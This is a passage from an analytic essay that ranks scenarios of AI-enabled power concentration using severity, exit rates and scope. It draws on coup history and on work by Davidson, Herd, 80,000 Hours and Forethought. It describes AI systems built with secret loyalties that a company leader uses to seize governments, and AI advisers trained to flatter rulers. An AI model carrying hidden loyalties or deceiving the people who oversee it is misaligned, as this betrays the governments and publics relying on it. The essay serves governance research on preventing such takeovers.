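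The remaining safeguard is AI that refuses unlawful orders. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It admits that a powerful leader could undo many such safeguards, though terms of service that a supplier enforces technically would be harder to remove than a written policy. Longview lists unsettled cases, including orders that look valid but that the AI predicts a court would strike down, and legal orders that still concentrate power. The Tunisian general who told Grewal that judging the president's order would itself be political faced the same problem. Law-following AI would help most against a sudden, plainly illegal seizure of power. If a leader first changed the law through a loyal parliament, the AI might enforce the new law more faithfully than human officials would.

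Nobody has tested any of this on a real government. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that AI could make this the most important century in history, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later set out the technical steps in far more detail, but it is still an argument about what a determined ruler could do. Some rulers might choose to share power or give it up, depending on their character.

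### What carries over

In the table below, "fully" means that AI gives no reason to discard a finding. It doesn't make a weak historical estimate any stronger.

| Historical finding | What it depended on | With limited AI | With AI that replaces nearly all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups against dictators usually lead to a new dictatorship | Winners want to keep power | Fully | Fully |
| Power grabs fail when the army refuses to help | Soldiers and officials who can say no | Fully | Not at all, unless the AI refuses unlawful orders |
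| Military regimes fall sooner than others | Officers prefer leaving office to splitting the army | Fully | Not at all under a single command |
| Rulers with small coalitions neglect the public | Supporters accept private rewards | Fully | Partly; no past ruler needed nobody |
| Foreign pressure leads to elections after coups | Dependence on aid | Fully | Partly; least in the leading AI power |
| New rulers hold elections to gain acceptance | Officers and citizens who could resist | Partly | Partly |
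| Some rulers negotiate a safe exit | A serious risk of removal by force | Fully | Not at all once the ruler is secure |
| Protest after a coup helps democracy | Soldiers who hesitate and workers who can strike | Partly | Not at all |
| Colleagues cause most forced exits | Separate command of armed force | Fully | Partly; only if command stays divided |
| Regimes usually survive a ruler's natural death | Allies who agree on a successor | Fully | Fully |

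## Heads of state, generals and AI company leaders compared

No president, general or company leader has used AI to seize a modern state. Past self-coups and coups offer a starting point for judging presidents and generals, but company leaders have almost no comparable record, so any ranking of the three rests mainly on argument.

The table compares the three roles in a country that starts as a democracy. Its entries are judgements, and people within each role differ a great deal.

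| | Head of state | General | AI company leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy at the start | High: an election win and lawful command of the army | Low: lawful command of some forces, but no claim to govern | None outside the company |
| Who can still stop them | Courts, legislature, army, AI suppliers | Other commanders, the head of state, AI suppliers | The board, staff and the whole state, if they find out in time |
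| Competence | Experienced in politics | Experienced in war and logistics | Strong in technology, untested in government |
| Openness to other views | Used to bargaining | Used to giving and taking orders | Varies with the person |
| Time horizon | Short while elections still matter | Often short, since officers can return to barracks | Long, with no fixed term |
| Reach beyond one country | Large for a leading power, small for most | Mostly limited to where the forces can go | Little armed force at first, but customers in many countries |

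Legitimacy can make a seizure of power less violent and harder to resist. Soldiers and citizens are used to obeying a head of state, so a president may need little force, and each step can look like ordinary government. A company leader who openly claimed to rule would meet immediate opposition, but might instead rule through an elected president who depended on the company's AI.

The state is the main obstacle for a company leader. Police can arrest an executive, and regulators can halt a product. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), cites the government shutdown of Fable, an Anthropic model, as a sign that governments are becoming aware of the security risks of advanced AI. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Companies have less standing to restrain a president. In his 2025 interview on The Cognitive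 Revolution, Davidson suggested that companies could write monitoring into their contracts with governments, but he thought they would need to word it carefully because it isn't really legitimate for a private company to constrain a government.

According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A company leader would therefore start with far fewer resources than the head of a major state. However, a company may sell the same AI system to dozens of governments, and any secret loyalty in that system would reach all of them. Davidson thinks a country leading in AI could also sell other countries systems secretly loyal to itself, or give favoured politicians there exclusive access to its best AI. A seizure of power in the United States could then do much of its harm abroad.

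A long time horizon used to be a good trait in a ruler. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down and taxes the same people for years has a reason to let them prosper, while one who is passing through takes everything. If AI does the work instead of those people, a long time horizon would mainly give a ruler a reason to invest in permanent control.

### Companies that governed territory

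The nearest precedents for company rule are the chartered companies, which European governments authorised to trade abroad and sometimes to wage war and govern. The English East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people there, and perhaps several times as many. The company still collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. The Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands in 1621 to control the nutmeg trade.

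Both companies were formidable businesses, but they treated the people they ruled badly because their shareholders wanted profits and their subjects had no say. The British Parliament began to restrict the East India Company in 1773, but the Crown didn't take over its territory until 1858, after a major rebellion.

The British South Africa Company came closer to attempting a coup. In December 1895 about 500 armed men, mostly company police, invaded the neighbouring Transvaal republic. Cecil Rhodes, who ran the company and was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, had backed the plan. They expected an uprising in Johannesburg to help them, but it barely happened, and the invaders surrendered within a week. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister, but the company kept governing its own territory until the 1920s.

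These cases are better evidence of how a company treats people who have no power over it than of whether a company could seize a modern state. The companies ruled distant peoples with the permission of a powerful home government, which could withdraw it, whereas an AI company's leader would have to overcome the home government. The companies also needed many soldiers, and the East India Company had about 200,000 in the early 1800s.

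### Competence and pluralism

In the interview, Davidson said that how bad an AI-enabled coup would be depends on the number of rulers, their competence and their values. He thinks people underrate competence, which helps a ruler manage a pandemic or calm a conflict. He expects company leaders to be more competent than heads of state, although some are more dogmatic than others and dogma would hinder them.

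The chartered companies' commercial skill did little for the people of Bengal, which is a reason to doubt that business ability makes someone a good ruler. AI could also narrow any gap between heads of state, generals and company leaders, because almost anyone could govern competently with excellent AI advice. A ruler's willingness to listen to that advice might then matter more than their own ability.

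Rulers can choose advisers that flatter them. Herd describes a Soviet regional party chief who assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Officials lie to rulers out of fear or ambition. An AI adviser need not have either motive, but a ruler could have it trained to agree. Davidson distinguishes AI that endorses whatever the ruler last said from equally loyal AI that challenges the ruler when that serves the ruler's interests. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, William MacAskill wants AI advisers that don't flatter their users, at least when they give political advice. A company leader who controls the training could remove that safeguard directly, while a president or general might have to get a supplier to do it.

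Competence can also make a regime harder to remove. Suppose an incompetent ruler has a severity of 0.6 and an exit rate of 5 per cent a year, and a competent one has a severity of 0.4 and an exit rate of 1 per cent. Over the next century, the incompetent ruler's regime would last about 20 years on average and the competent one's about 63. Multiplying severity by duration gives 12 for the incompetent ruler and 25 for the competent one, so the competent ruler would do about twice the harm. To do less harm than the incompetent ruler, the competent one would need a severity below 0.19.

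Skill at governing and skill at keeping power don't always go together. Stalin was very good at removing rivals, but his farm policy led to a famine that killed millions. Such a ruler scores badly on both severity and persistence. Davidson's argument for competence is strongest for someone who governs well but has no special talent for staying in power, but there is little reason to expect AI to improve only one of these skills.

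Pluralism doesn't involve the same trade-off. Davidson thinks one of the worst things a dictator could do is impose a single vision of society, and that it would be much better to let people with many different ideologies develop and argue for their ideas. That would make the rule less severe and leave critics and rivals who might later disperse the power. But a dictator can withdraw tolerance at any time, and one open-minded ruler is a poor substitute for many rulers with different views. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* puts the best number of powerholders between ten thousand and a million, considering only the benefits of having different moral views represented.

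It is hard to say which role attracts the most open-minded people. Democratic politicians get practice at being open-minded because they have to win over people who disagree with them, but those who seize power no longer want to persuade their opponents.

### Does seizing power select for bad character?

Many people expect anyone who seizes power to have a bad character. They reason that some people care much less than others about whom they hurt, and that these people want power more and are better at getting it. They also reason that an illegal seizure deters anyone with scruples, and that a ruler's character determines how everyone else fares. Some of these steps have much stronger evidence than others.

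People differ in how much they care about others. Psychologists measure this through traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, which tend to occur together. In 2021 Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 per cent of people are psychopathic. The figure was 1.2 per cent with a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour.

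Some studies also suggest that people with these traits seek power and obtain it. Houston (2019) linked all four traits to a stronger desire for power. Sanz-García's team put the rate of psychopathy at 12.9 per cent in samples of managers, executives and certain other professionals. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a short questionnaire on dark traits. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. This research concerns ordinary careers rather than coups, and most of it relies on self-reports, in which ambitious people have good reason to hide such traits.

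The effect of an illegal seizure is much harder to estimate. Suppose that 12.9 per cent of the people in a position to seize power are psychopathic. If they are twice as likely as the others to try and succeed, they will make up 23 per cent of successful usurpers. If they are ten times as likely, they will make up 60 per cent. Nobody has measured this multiplier, and AI could change it.

A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that AI might weaken the selection, because taking over with AI might require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate other people, but more technical foresight and a better grasp of what is at stake. The commenter was therefore unsure whether the winner's values would be worse than average, though they had a low opinion of average values. This argument applies better to a company leader than to a general, who would probably still have to outmanoeuvre other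 commanders. But a company leader who relied on secret loyalties would have to deceive colleagues for months or years, which selects for a different kind of bad character.

AI could also make seizures of power more common, even if it made the typical usurper less cruel. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that a coup needing little violence would tempt people who would never order soldiers to shoot. Total expected harm might then rise even if the average seizure became less severe.

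Character may matter less than circumstances once someone is in power. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that reaching the top of an autocracy selects mostly for competence, and that much of what looks like cruelty comes from the need to buy off cronies and crush rivals. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want after learning all the relevant facts and becoming wiser.) *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* similarly argues that the Chinese Communist Party's leaders would have less to fear from protest and dissenting speech if everyone knew that overthrowing the government was impossible.

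King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home, but from 1885 to 1908 he personally controlled the Congo Free State, where his agents took hostages and killed people to force others to collect rubber. The Congolese were no threat to his throne in Brussels. Leopold wanted money, and nobody in the Congo could stop him. His case supports the view that circumstances matter, since the same man ruled so differently in two places. But the circumstance that mattered was outside constraint, and a secure dictator would have none.

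### Fanaticism

A ruler can do enormous harm without being selfish or sadistic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They may be sincere and ready to die for their cause, so screening leaders for dark traits would miss some of them. However, leaders of fanatical movements have usually had strong dark traits too.

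The report attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, about 174 million people, to fanatical actors. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities in that period. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War. The report acknowledges that it was not written by historians and that many of its classifications are debatable. The Second World War, for instance, appears as several separate atrocities. But the deadliest events account for so much of the total that a few reclassifications would probably not change the general finding.

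Fanaticism complicates Davidson's emphasis on competence. Dogma leads to terrible decisions, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused one of the deadliest famines in history. Yet Mao, Hitler and Stalin were very good at gaining power, and fanatical regimes have often allowed practical thinking in areas such as weapons development. Fanatics may also plan further ahead than elected leaders, because they are working towards a final victory.

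In the past, a fanatic needed a mass following to take and keep control of a state, so the danger came mainly from politicians and revolutionaries. If AI replaced those followers, a company leader with a private ideology could be as dangerous as the head of a large movement, and much harder to notice beforehand.

### Would an absolute ruler improve?

Herd is unusually optimistic about absolute power. His essay grew out of an exchange with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, who expects terrible results if powerful AI obeys only one or a few people. Herd believes most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. He argues that past rulers exploited their subjects because they needed the labour, feared torture or death if they lost power, and received bad information. His example is Russian serf owners, who he says were seldom sadistic but would have become poor if they had freed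 their serfs.

A ruler with obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would have none of these problems and could make everyone rich while giving up very little. Herd expects such a ruler to become kinder over decades or centuries of safe reflection with an honest AI adviser. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. He stresses that he is very uncertain and doesn't consider this a safe plan.

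One commenter replied that Herd had only described ordinary bad character, since bad people hurt others for small gains. Herd answered that the gain would no longer exist. That answer holds for goods such as rubber and grain, but some rulers want things only other people can give them, such as submission. Herd himself lists the desire for adulation among the risks.

Flattery is another weakness in the argument. Herd thinks few rulers would order their AI to flatter them, partly because they would remember giving the order. But he concedes that leaders attract sycophants and that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, so a ruler could still demand a flattering AI.

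Reflection could also leave the worst values intact. Herd accepts that it would make a ruler's values more coherent, which is very bad if they were already cruel. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* identifies malevolence and fanaticism as the main concerns, because a sadist may enjoy other people's suffering for its own sake and a fanatic may think it morally right. In a survey of six countries reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 11 to 25 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, agreed that people should create a hell if none existed and gave consistent answers to related questions. The survey was online, its questions were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the participants, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would actually do.

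The LessWrong post on dictators' values replies that a vengeful ruler might torture particular enemies but probably wouldn't create vast numbers of new victims. Its author also thinks people who hold power can't risk the distorted thinking that real fanaticism requires. Hitler and Mao seem to be counterexamples.

Even a ruler capable of improvement might never improve. If a harsh ruler has a 2 per cent chance each year of reforming for good, the expected number of harsh years in the next century is about 43. Now suppose that each year an unreformed ruler also has a 2 per cent chance of permanently barring the AI from raising the subject again. Half of such rulers would never reform, and the expected number of harsh years would rise to about 62.

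Herd mainly forecasts where such rule would settle in the very long run, and he accepts that the transition could be rough. A ranking that covers the next century would mostly be about that transition. His assumptions also fit very few seizures of power. A general with robot soldiers in one country would still have foreign enemies, and a company leader who had just overthrown a government would have many enemies at home. Both would have the fears that Herd blames for the cruelty of past rulers, and far better means of acting on them than those rulers had.

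## A worked ranking of six AI scenarios

Multiplying severity, persistence and scope ranks specific AI scenarios by how bad they would be, leaving aside how likely they are. On The Cognitive Revolution, interviewer Gus Docker doubted that anyone should try to rank coups by how bad they are, and asked Davidson which factors mattered instead. Working through the numbers is still useful because it shows which assumptions decide the order.

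### The six scenarios

All six scenarios begin in a rich democracy that, like the United States, leads the world in AI and has about 4 per cent of the world's people. In each, AI can already replace nearly all soldiers and officials.

1. The leader of an AI company builds secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies then buy. The leader later uses those systems to take control, and rules alone.
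2. An elected president fills the army and the civil service with AI that is openly loyal to the president. Courts, legislators and voters can no longer remove the president.
3. A few generals use automated forces to overthrow an elected government. They rule as a junta and share a single command over the machines.
4. About ten company and government leaders jointly take control of the strongest AI. Each keeps enough independent power to block the others.
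5. A ruling party with millions of members stops holding competitive elections. The army, the police and the ministries each control their own AI, so no single leader commands all of it.
6. A few AI companies come to earn most of the country's income and shape most public decisions, without anyone seizing power. Elections continue, but they no longer change who decides.

The fourth scenario resembles a fictional example from 80,000 Hours, in which government officials and company executives share a nine-seat council that directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. One company holds three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Within a few years, executives from that company and one other use the AI that drafts and evaluates proposals to steer every major decision. Control can therefore shift to a few people even while every council member keeps their seat.

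### Where the numbers come from

Every severity score is a judgement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that one could estimate severity by giving each affected person a number from 0 to 1 for the damage to their health, but adds that such methods would need much more research before anyone could apply them to AI. The scores here are even harder to estimate because they cover everything people value.

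Even a ruler who made everyone rich could get a high score, because without the seizure, people in a country that leads in AI might have had great wealth as well as freedom. 80,000 Hours argues that even a benevolent dictatorship would leave most people powerless, allow fewer ways of life and reduce moral reflection. It asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. It accepts that rulers might share the wealth and that secure rulers would have less reason to torture dissidents, but it doesn't find these arguments convincing. The range for a single ruler is therefore wide, from 0.2 to 0.9.

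The company leader and the president both get a central score of 0.6 because there is no good evidence about which would be worse. The junta gets 0.5 and the ten joint rulers 0.4, because historical evidence moderately supports preferring several rulers who can remove one another. The ruling party also gets 0.4, because a large membership has not prevented severe repression. Gradual concentration gets 0.2. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the consequences of concentration depend partly on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. If both survived, the harm might be very small, so its range starts at 0.05.

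Three of the exit rates start from historical data. Personalist regimes have ended at a rate of about 4.4 per cent a year. About two-thirds of autocrats' forced exits were coups, and a president who controlled all the armed AI would have little reason to fear one. Removing two-thirds of the historical rate leaves about 1.5 per cent. The same adjustment lowers the junta's rate from 13 per cent to about 4. The adjustment is crude because the two-thirds figure covers the exits of leaders rather than the ends of regimes, and it excludes leaders who left peacefully.

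The junta could also become more secure over time. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones but become more durable when one person gains control. The junta's range therefore runs from the president's 1.5 per cent to the unadjusted 13 per cent.

Single-party regimes have ended at about 1.7 per cent a year. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* reports that autocracies born of revolution, many of which had strong parties, lasted nearly 40 years on average, which would imply about 2.5 per cent. The ruling party's 2 per cent lies between these figures. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* points out that single-party regimes fall to palace coups, but the 2 per cent needs no reduction for coups because separate institutions still control armed force in this scenario.

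The other exit rates are judgements. The company leader's rate is 3 per cent, twice the president's, because the company leader has no claim to govern and many states would want to expose the secret loyalties. Joint rule also gets 3 per cent, halfway between the junta and the party. Gradual concentration gets 2 per cent, since elections and courts could reverse it but voters may not notice what they have lost. The lower limit of 0.5 per cent, used for every scenario except the junta, is a guess at the risk that the machines fail or turn out disloyal.

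The lowest value for scope, 0.04, is the home country's share of the world's population. The highest is 1, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers it possible that one country, one company or even one person could end up with almost all global power. For comparison, Geddes and colleagues noted in 2014 that China's regime governed about a fifth of the world's people. The central values are judgements based on the assumptions that a company's systems spread to more countries than a president's or a party's influence does, that joint rulers can use the company's reach, that AI companies gain power gradually in many countries at once, and that the junta's power stays within its own country.

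| Scenario | Severity | Yearly exit rate | Basis of central exit rate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 0.6 (0.2–0.9) | 3% (0.5–10%) | Judgement | 0.2 (0.04–1) |
| Head of state | 0.6 (0.2–0.9) | 1.5% (0.5–4.4%) | Adjusted data | 0.1 (0.04–1) |
| Junta | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 4% (1.5–13%) | Adjusted data | 0.04 (0.04–1) |
| Joint rule | 0.4 (0.1–0.7) | 3% (0.5–10%) | Judgement | 0.2 (0.04–1) |
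| Ruling party | 0.4 (0.1–0.7) | 2% (0.5–2.5%) | Data, rounded | 0.1 (0.04–1) |
| Gradual concentration | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 2% (0.5–10%) | Judgement | 0.3 (0.04–1) |

The upper limits of 4.4, 13 and 2.5 per cent come from data, and the three limits of 10 per cent are judgements.

### The loss over a century

The loss is severity multiplied by the expected years of rule within the next 100 years and by scope. For the head of state, the exit-rate formula gives:

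(1 − 0.985^100) / 0.015 = (1 − 0.22) / 0.015 = 52 years

The loss is then 0.6 × 52 × 0.1, or about 3.1 units, where one unit is a year in which all of humanity loses everything it values.

| Scenario | Expected years of rule | Loss over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 31.7 | 3.8 |
| Head of state | 52.0 | 3.1 |
| Gradual concentration | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Joint rule | 31.7 | 2.5 |
| Ruling party | 43.4 | 1.7 |
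| Junta | 24.6 | 0.5 |

The company leader ranks first because of scope. The president would rule for about 20 years longer on average, but would rule half as many people. Gradual concentration is the mildest scenario but ranks third because it affects the most people.

No scenario is worse than all the others on every dimension. However, the junta scores as less severe, less durable and narrower than both the company leader's regime and the president's, so it ranks as less bad than either under any weighting of these three scores.

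### Changing one number at a time

Each range below shows how a scenario's loss changes when one number varies from its mildest to its worst value while the other two stay at their central values.

| Scenario | Changing severity | Changing exit rate | Changing scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 1.3–5.7 | 1.2–9.5 | 0.8–19 |
| Head of state | 1.0–4.7 | 1.3–4.7 | 1.2–31 |
| Gradual concentration | 0.7–6.5 | 0.6–4.7 | 0.3–8.7 |
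| Joint rule | 0.6–4.4 | 0.8–6.3 | 0.5–13 |
| Ruling party | 0.4–3.0 | 1.5–3.2 | 0.7–17 |
| Junta | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–1.0 | 0.5–12 |

Scope affects the ranking most. Any of the six scenarios would rank first if it alone reached the whole world, so changing scope can reverse the order of any of the fifteen pairs. Changing a single severity score or exit rate can reverse only eleven. The other four pair the junta with each scenario except the ruling party, and the junta stays lower in all four.

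Small changes in the inputs would swap the top two. The president overtakes the company leader if the president's regime covers more than about 12 per cent of the world's people instead of 10, or if the company leader's exit rate is 4 per cent instead of 3. If none of the six spread beyond the home country, the president would come first with 1.2, followed by the company leader with 0.8, the ruling party with 0.7, joint rule and the junta with about 0.5 each, and gradual concentration with 0.3. Anyone who thinks a company takeover would be worse than a presidential one therefore needs an argument about its reach, or evidence that company leaders would be crueller or harder to remove.

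The figures for a worldwide regime are probably too high. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, and many of them would have less freedom to lose. Suppose the company leader's rule had a severity of 0.6 for people in democracies and 0.4 for everyone else. The worldwide average would be about 0.45, and the loss at full scope would be 14 instead of 19.

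Another adjustment works in the opposite direction, because the exit rates treat a regime as over even when another dictatorship replaces it. Using the record since the Cold War, Geddes and colleagues put the chance of democracy at 67 per cent after a dominant-party regime falls and 50 per cent after a personalist one. If every new dictatorship were as bad and as large as the old one, only a change to democracy would end the harm. The president's exit rate would then halve to 0.75 per cent, raising the loss from 3.1 to 4.2. The party's loss would rise from 1.7 to 2.2, and the company leader's, using the 50 per cent figure for personalist regimes, from 3.8 to 6.2.

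People who mainly want to avoid disaster might rank the scenarios by their worst cases. With all three numbers at their worst, the company leader and the president tie at 71, joint rule and the ruling party tie at 55, the junta has 42 and gradual concentration has 39. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends this kind of check for government crisis measures. In its small pilot, most decision rules favoured the same measures. Mobilising government institutions came at or near the top under most rules, but almost disappeared under a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright.

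The choice of scenarios also affects the result. According to the same paper, 12 of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they drew up. A ranking with five kinds of takeover by a company and one kind by a junta could similarly fill the top places with companies.

### When exit rates fall close to zero

Suppose AI makes every regime ten times as secure, so that the exit rates fall to between 0.15 and 0.4 per cent. Over a century, the six regimes would last 83 to 93 years on average, up from 25 to 52. Their persistence would then differ little, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on severity and scope.

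| Scenario | Loss over 100 years | Loss over 1,000 years | 100 years, exit rates ten times lower | 1,000 years, exit rates ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 3.8 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 38 |
| Head of state | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 31 |
| Gradual concentration | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 26 |
| Joint rule | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 25 |
| Ruling party | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Junta | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

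With the lower exit rates, joint rule moves from fourth place to second over a century. The president's rule is more severe and more durable, but joint rule covers twice as many people, which now outweighs both factors.

With the original exit rates, extending the horizon to 1,000 years changes little, because most of the regimes would have ended within the first century. The president ties with the company leader, because the president's regime is the most likely to last into the second century. When the exit rates are ten times lower, the losses over 1,000 years are roughly three to six times as large as over a century, and the original ranking returns because even small differences in exit rates have time to affect the losses.

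If the exit rates were exactly zero, that order would not return at any time horizon. Every regime would last the whole period, so each loss would equal severity times scope times the number of years. Over a century, the losses would be 12 for the company leader, 8 for joint rule, 6 each for the president and gradual concentration, 4 for the ruling party and 2 for the junta. Over a thousand years, all six would be ten times larger.

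Permanent rule can cause losses on this scale without being worldwide. Davidson describes a future in which the United States stays democratic while Xi Jinping uses AI to make his control of China extremely robust. China already has one-party rule, so the added severity might be only 0.2. With a scope of 0.2, a regime that never fell would cause a loss of 40 over 1,000 years, slightly more than the company leader's 38. These long-run figures also depend on severity staying the same for 1,000 years, which nobody can know.

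### Counting breadth twice

The size and independence of the ruling coalition already affect the scores for severity and persistence. Geddes and colleagues classify regimes partly by whether the leadership group can constrain the dictator, and they separate military regimes from personalist ones even when the ruling groups are the same size. An exit rate from their data therefore reflects some of what people mean by breadth.

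Suppose an analyst lowers the ruling party's severity from 0.6 to 0.4 because its institutions can check the leader, and then halves its total loss as a bonus for broad rule. The loss falls to 0.9, but the analyst has counted the same advantage twice. Historical evidence suggests that broad rule is harder to reverse, since party regimes have outlasted narrower ones, so it doesn't support raising the exit rate as well.

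*The Loss of Control Playbook* risks a similar overlap. It plots 12 AI scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy. A disaster that costs more because it lasts longer could then score highly on both.

A reader can find double counting by listing the reason for every adjustment and looking for one that appears twice. A single fact can properly affect two scores, but each effect needs its own evidence. For example, under party rule, discussion among rulers may reduce severity, and the careers the party offers may make the regime last longer.

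### Treating a durable regime as a good one

In a ranking of harms, durability makes any harmful regime worse. This is easy to miss because political scientists often call long-lived dictatorships "resilient" or "stable", which sound like praise, and because a low exit rate in a table looks like a low risk.

Lower one exit rate and leave everything else alone. If the scenario then looks better, someone has entered persistence the wrong way round.

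A secure ruler might need less repression, and the ranking should reflect that with a lower severity score. If the president's exit rate fell from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, expected years of rule would rise from 52 to 79. Severity would then have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.4 for the extra security to reduce total harm. Similarly, a regime that collapses into civil war may leave people worse off than if it had survived, but the ranking should count the war as a separate loss.

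### False precision

Gradual concentration scores 2.60 and joint rule 2.54. If the severity of joint rule were 0.41 instead of 0.40, the two would swap places, and nobody can judge severity that finely. A more realistic change of 0.1 in the severity of gradual concentration would move it from third place to first. The top four scenarios are therefore too close to separate. The ruling party scores somewhat lower, and the junta is clearly last as long as it stays within one country.

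A gap between two scenarios is too small to trust if the smallest reasonable change to one judgement would reverse it. Decimal places and narrow intervals can make such a gap look reliable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, experts gave the risk from dangerous AI capabilities an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. They put its likelihood of catastrophic harm at 21.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, but the experts could all be wrong in the same way. The study also compares a future without new safeguards to one with moderate safeguards, and acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different safeguards.

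Missing error bars can mislead readers too. Two of the scenarios in *The Loss of Control Playbook* have none, because there was only one estimate of each. These scenarios can look the most certain on the graph even though they have the least evidence behind them.

*Capability-Based Planning* uses three-point scales for this reason. With so few raters, its authors prefer a reliable order to a detailed but noisy one.

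### Judging actors by political sympathy

People tend to imagine a takeover by someone they already dislike. A person who distrusts technology companies may give the company leader a severity of 0.9 and the president 0.3, while someone who fears the government may do the reverse. With the central exit rates and scopes, the first person would get losses of 5.7 for the company leader and 1.6 for the president. The second would get 1.9 and 4.7, so their rankings would reflect their politics more than facts about AI.

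Davidson warned that discussions of a ruler's values can become "very specific and finger pointing". Judgements of competence can be political too. Davidson cited Donald Trump's tariffs as an example of a leader ignoring good advice, though he said he didn't know the economic details. Someone who supports the tariffs might see Trump as resisting bad advice.

One test for political bias is to replace the imagined ruler with someone from the other side who has the same powers, faces the same checks and has treated opponents the same way. If the severity score changes, the difference comes from sympathy. A record of accepting court rulings or leaving office after defeat is a legitimate reason for a lower score, provided it counts equally for politicians of every party.

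## Using the ranking to set priorities

The path to concentrated power with the worst long-run outcome is not always the best one to work on. It may be almost impossible to prevent or very unlikely to happen, or so many people may already be working on it that one more would make little difference.

The value of extra work on a path is roughly the loss if that path occurs, times the probability that it occurs, times the share of that probability the work would remove. That share tends to fall as more people join, because the first to arrive take the most promising projects.

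The example below compares a company leader taking power through secret loyalties with power gradually concentrating in a few AI companies. The losses are the central estimates for a century, and the other figures are illustrative.

| | Company leader | Gradual concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Probability | 2% | 10% |
| Share of that probability ten more people would remove | 10% | 5% |
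| Loss averted | 0.0076 | 0.0130 |

Ten people would do about 70 per cent more good by working to prevent gradual concentration than by working to prevent a company leader from taking power, even though gradual concentration does a third less damage and they would remove only half as large a share of its risk. But if so many others already worked on gradual concentration that the ten could remove less than about 3 per cent of its risk, they would do more good by working on the risk from a company leader.

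80,000 Hours says that many people in government, the law and universities already help to prevent moderate concentrations of power, but that only a few dozen were working on the extreme, AI-driven kind as of September 2025. The only public grant round it knew of then was worth $4 million. More funding has since become available. Longview Philanthropy expected typical grants from its 2026 call to start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year.

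Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that extreme power concentration is so neglected compared with human extinction that it could be a hundredth as important and still compete for extra effort. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already working on a problem, this requires a hundred times as many people to be working on extinction. With 40 people working on power concentration, that would be about 4,000.

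Some likely outcomes are also very hard to change. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of an AI-enabled seizure by their leaders, who already hold much of the power, but that preventing it sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". For the same reason, Longview plans to focus on how democratic governments use AI. Timing matters too. Hadshar thinks power grabs may come at the end of a long, messy process, when today's plans for protecting the US government could be irrelevant. Earlier steps may therefore be easier to influence.

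### How likely a seizure is

In his 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. Without AI, he would have put the risk of a coup at about 2 per cent, based on existing political trends. He expects the danger to peak during a transition, after which AI systems that maintain a balance of power could make democracies much safer than they are now. Spreading the 10 per cent evenly over 30 years, at about 0.35 per cent a year, would therefore be misleading.

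Davidson also gave AXRP a figure of 10 per cent in August 2025, but called it "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup needs two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance. For a company leader, these might be deciding to do something as extreme as building in secret loyalties, and then making the plan work technically. The chance of both is 16 per cent, so a total of 10 per cent implies a chance of about 63 per cent for everything else the coup requires. He then wondered whether he should add the risks from companies and governments. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19 per cent.

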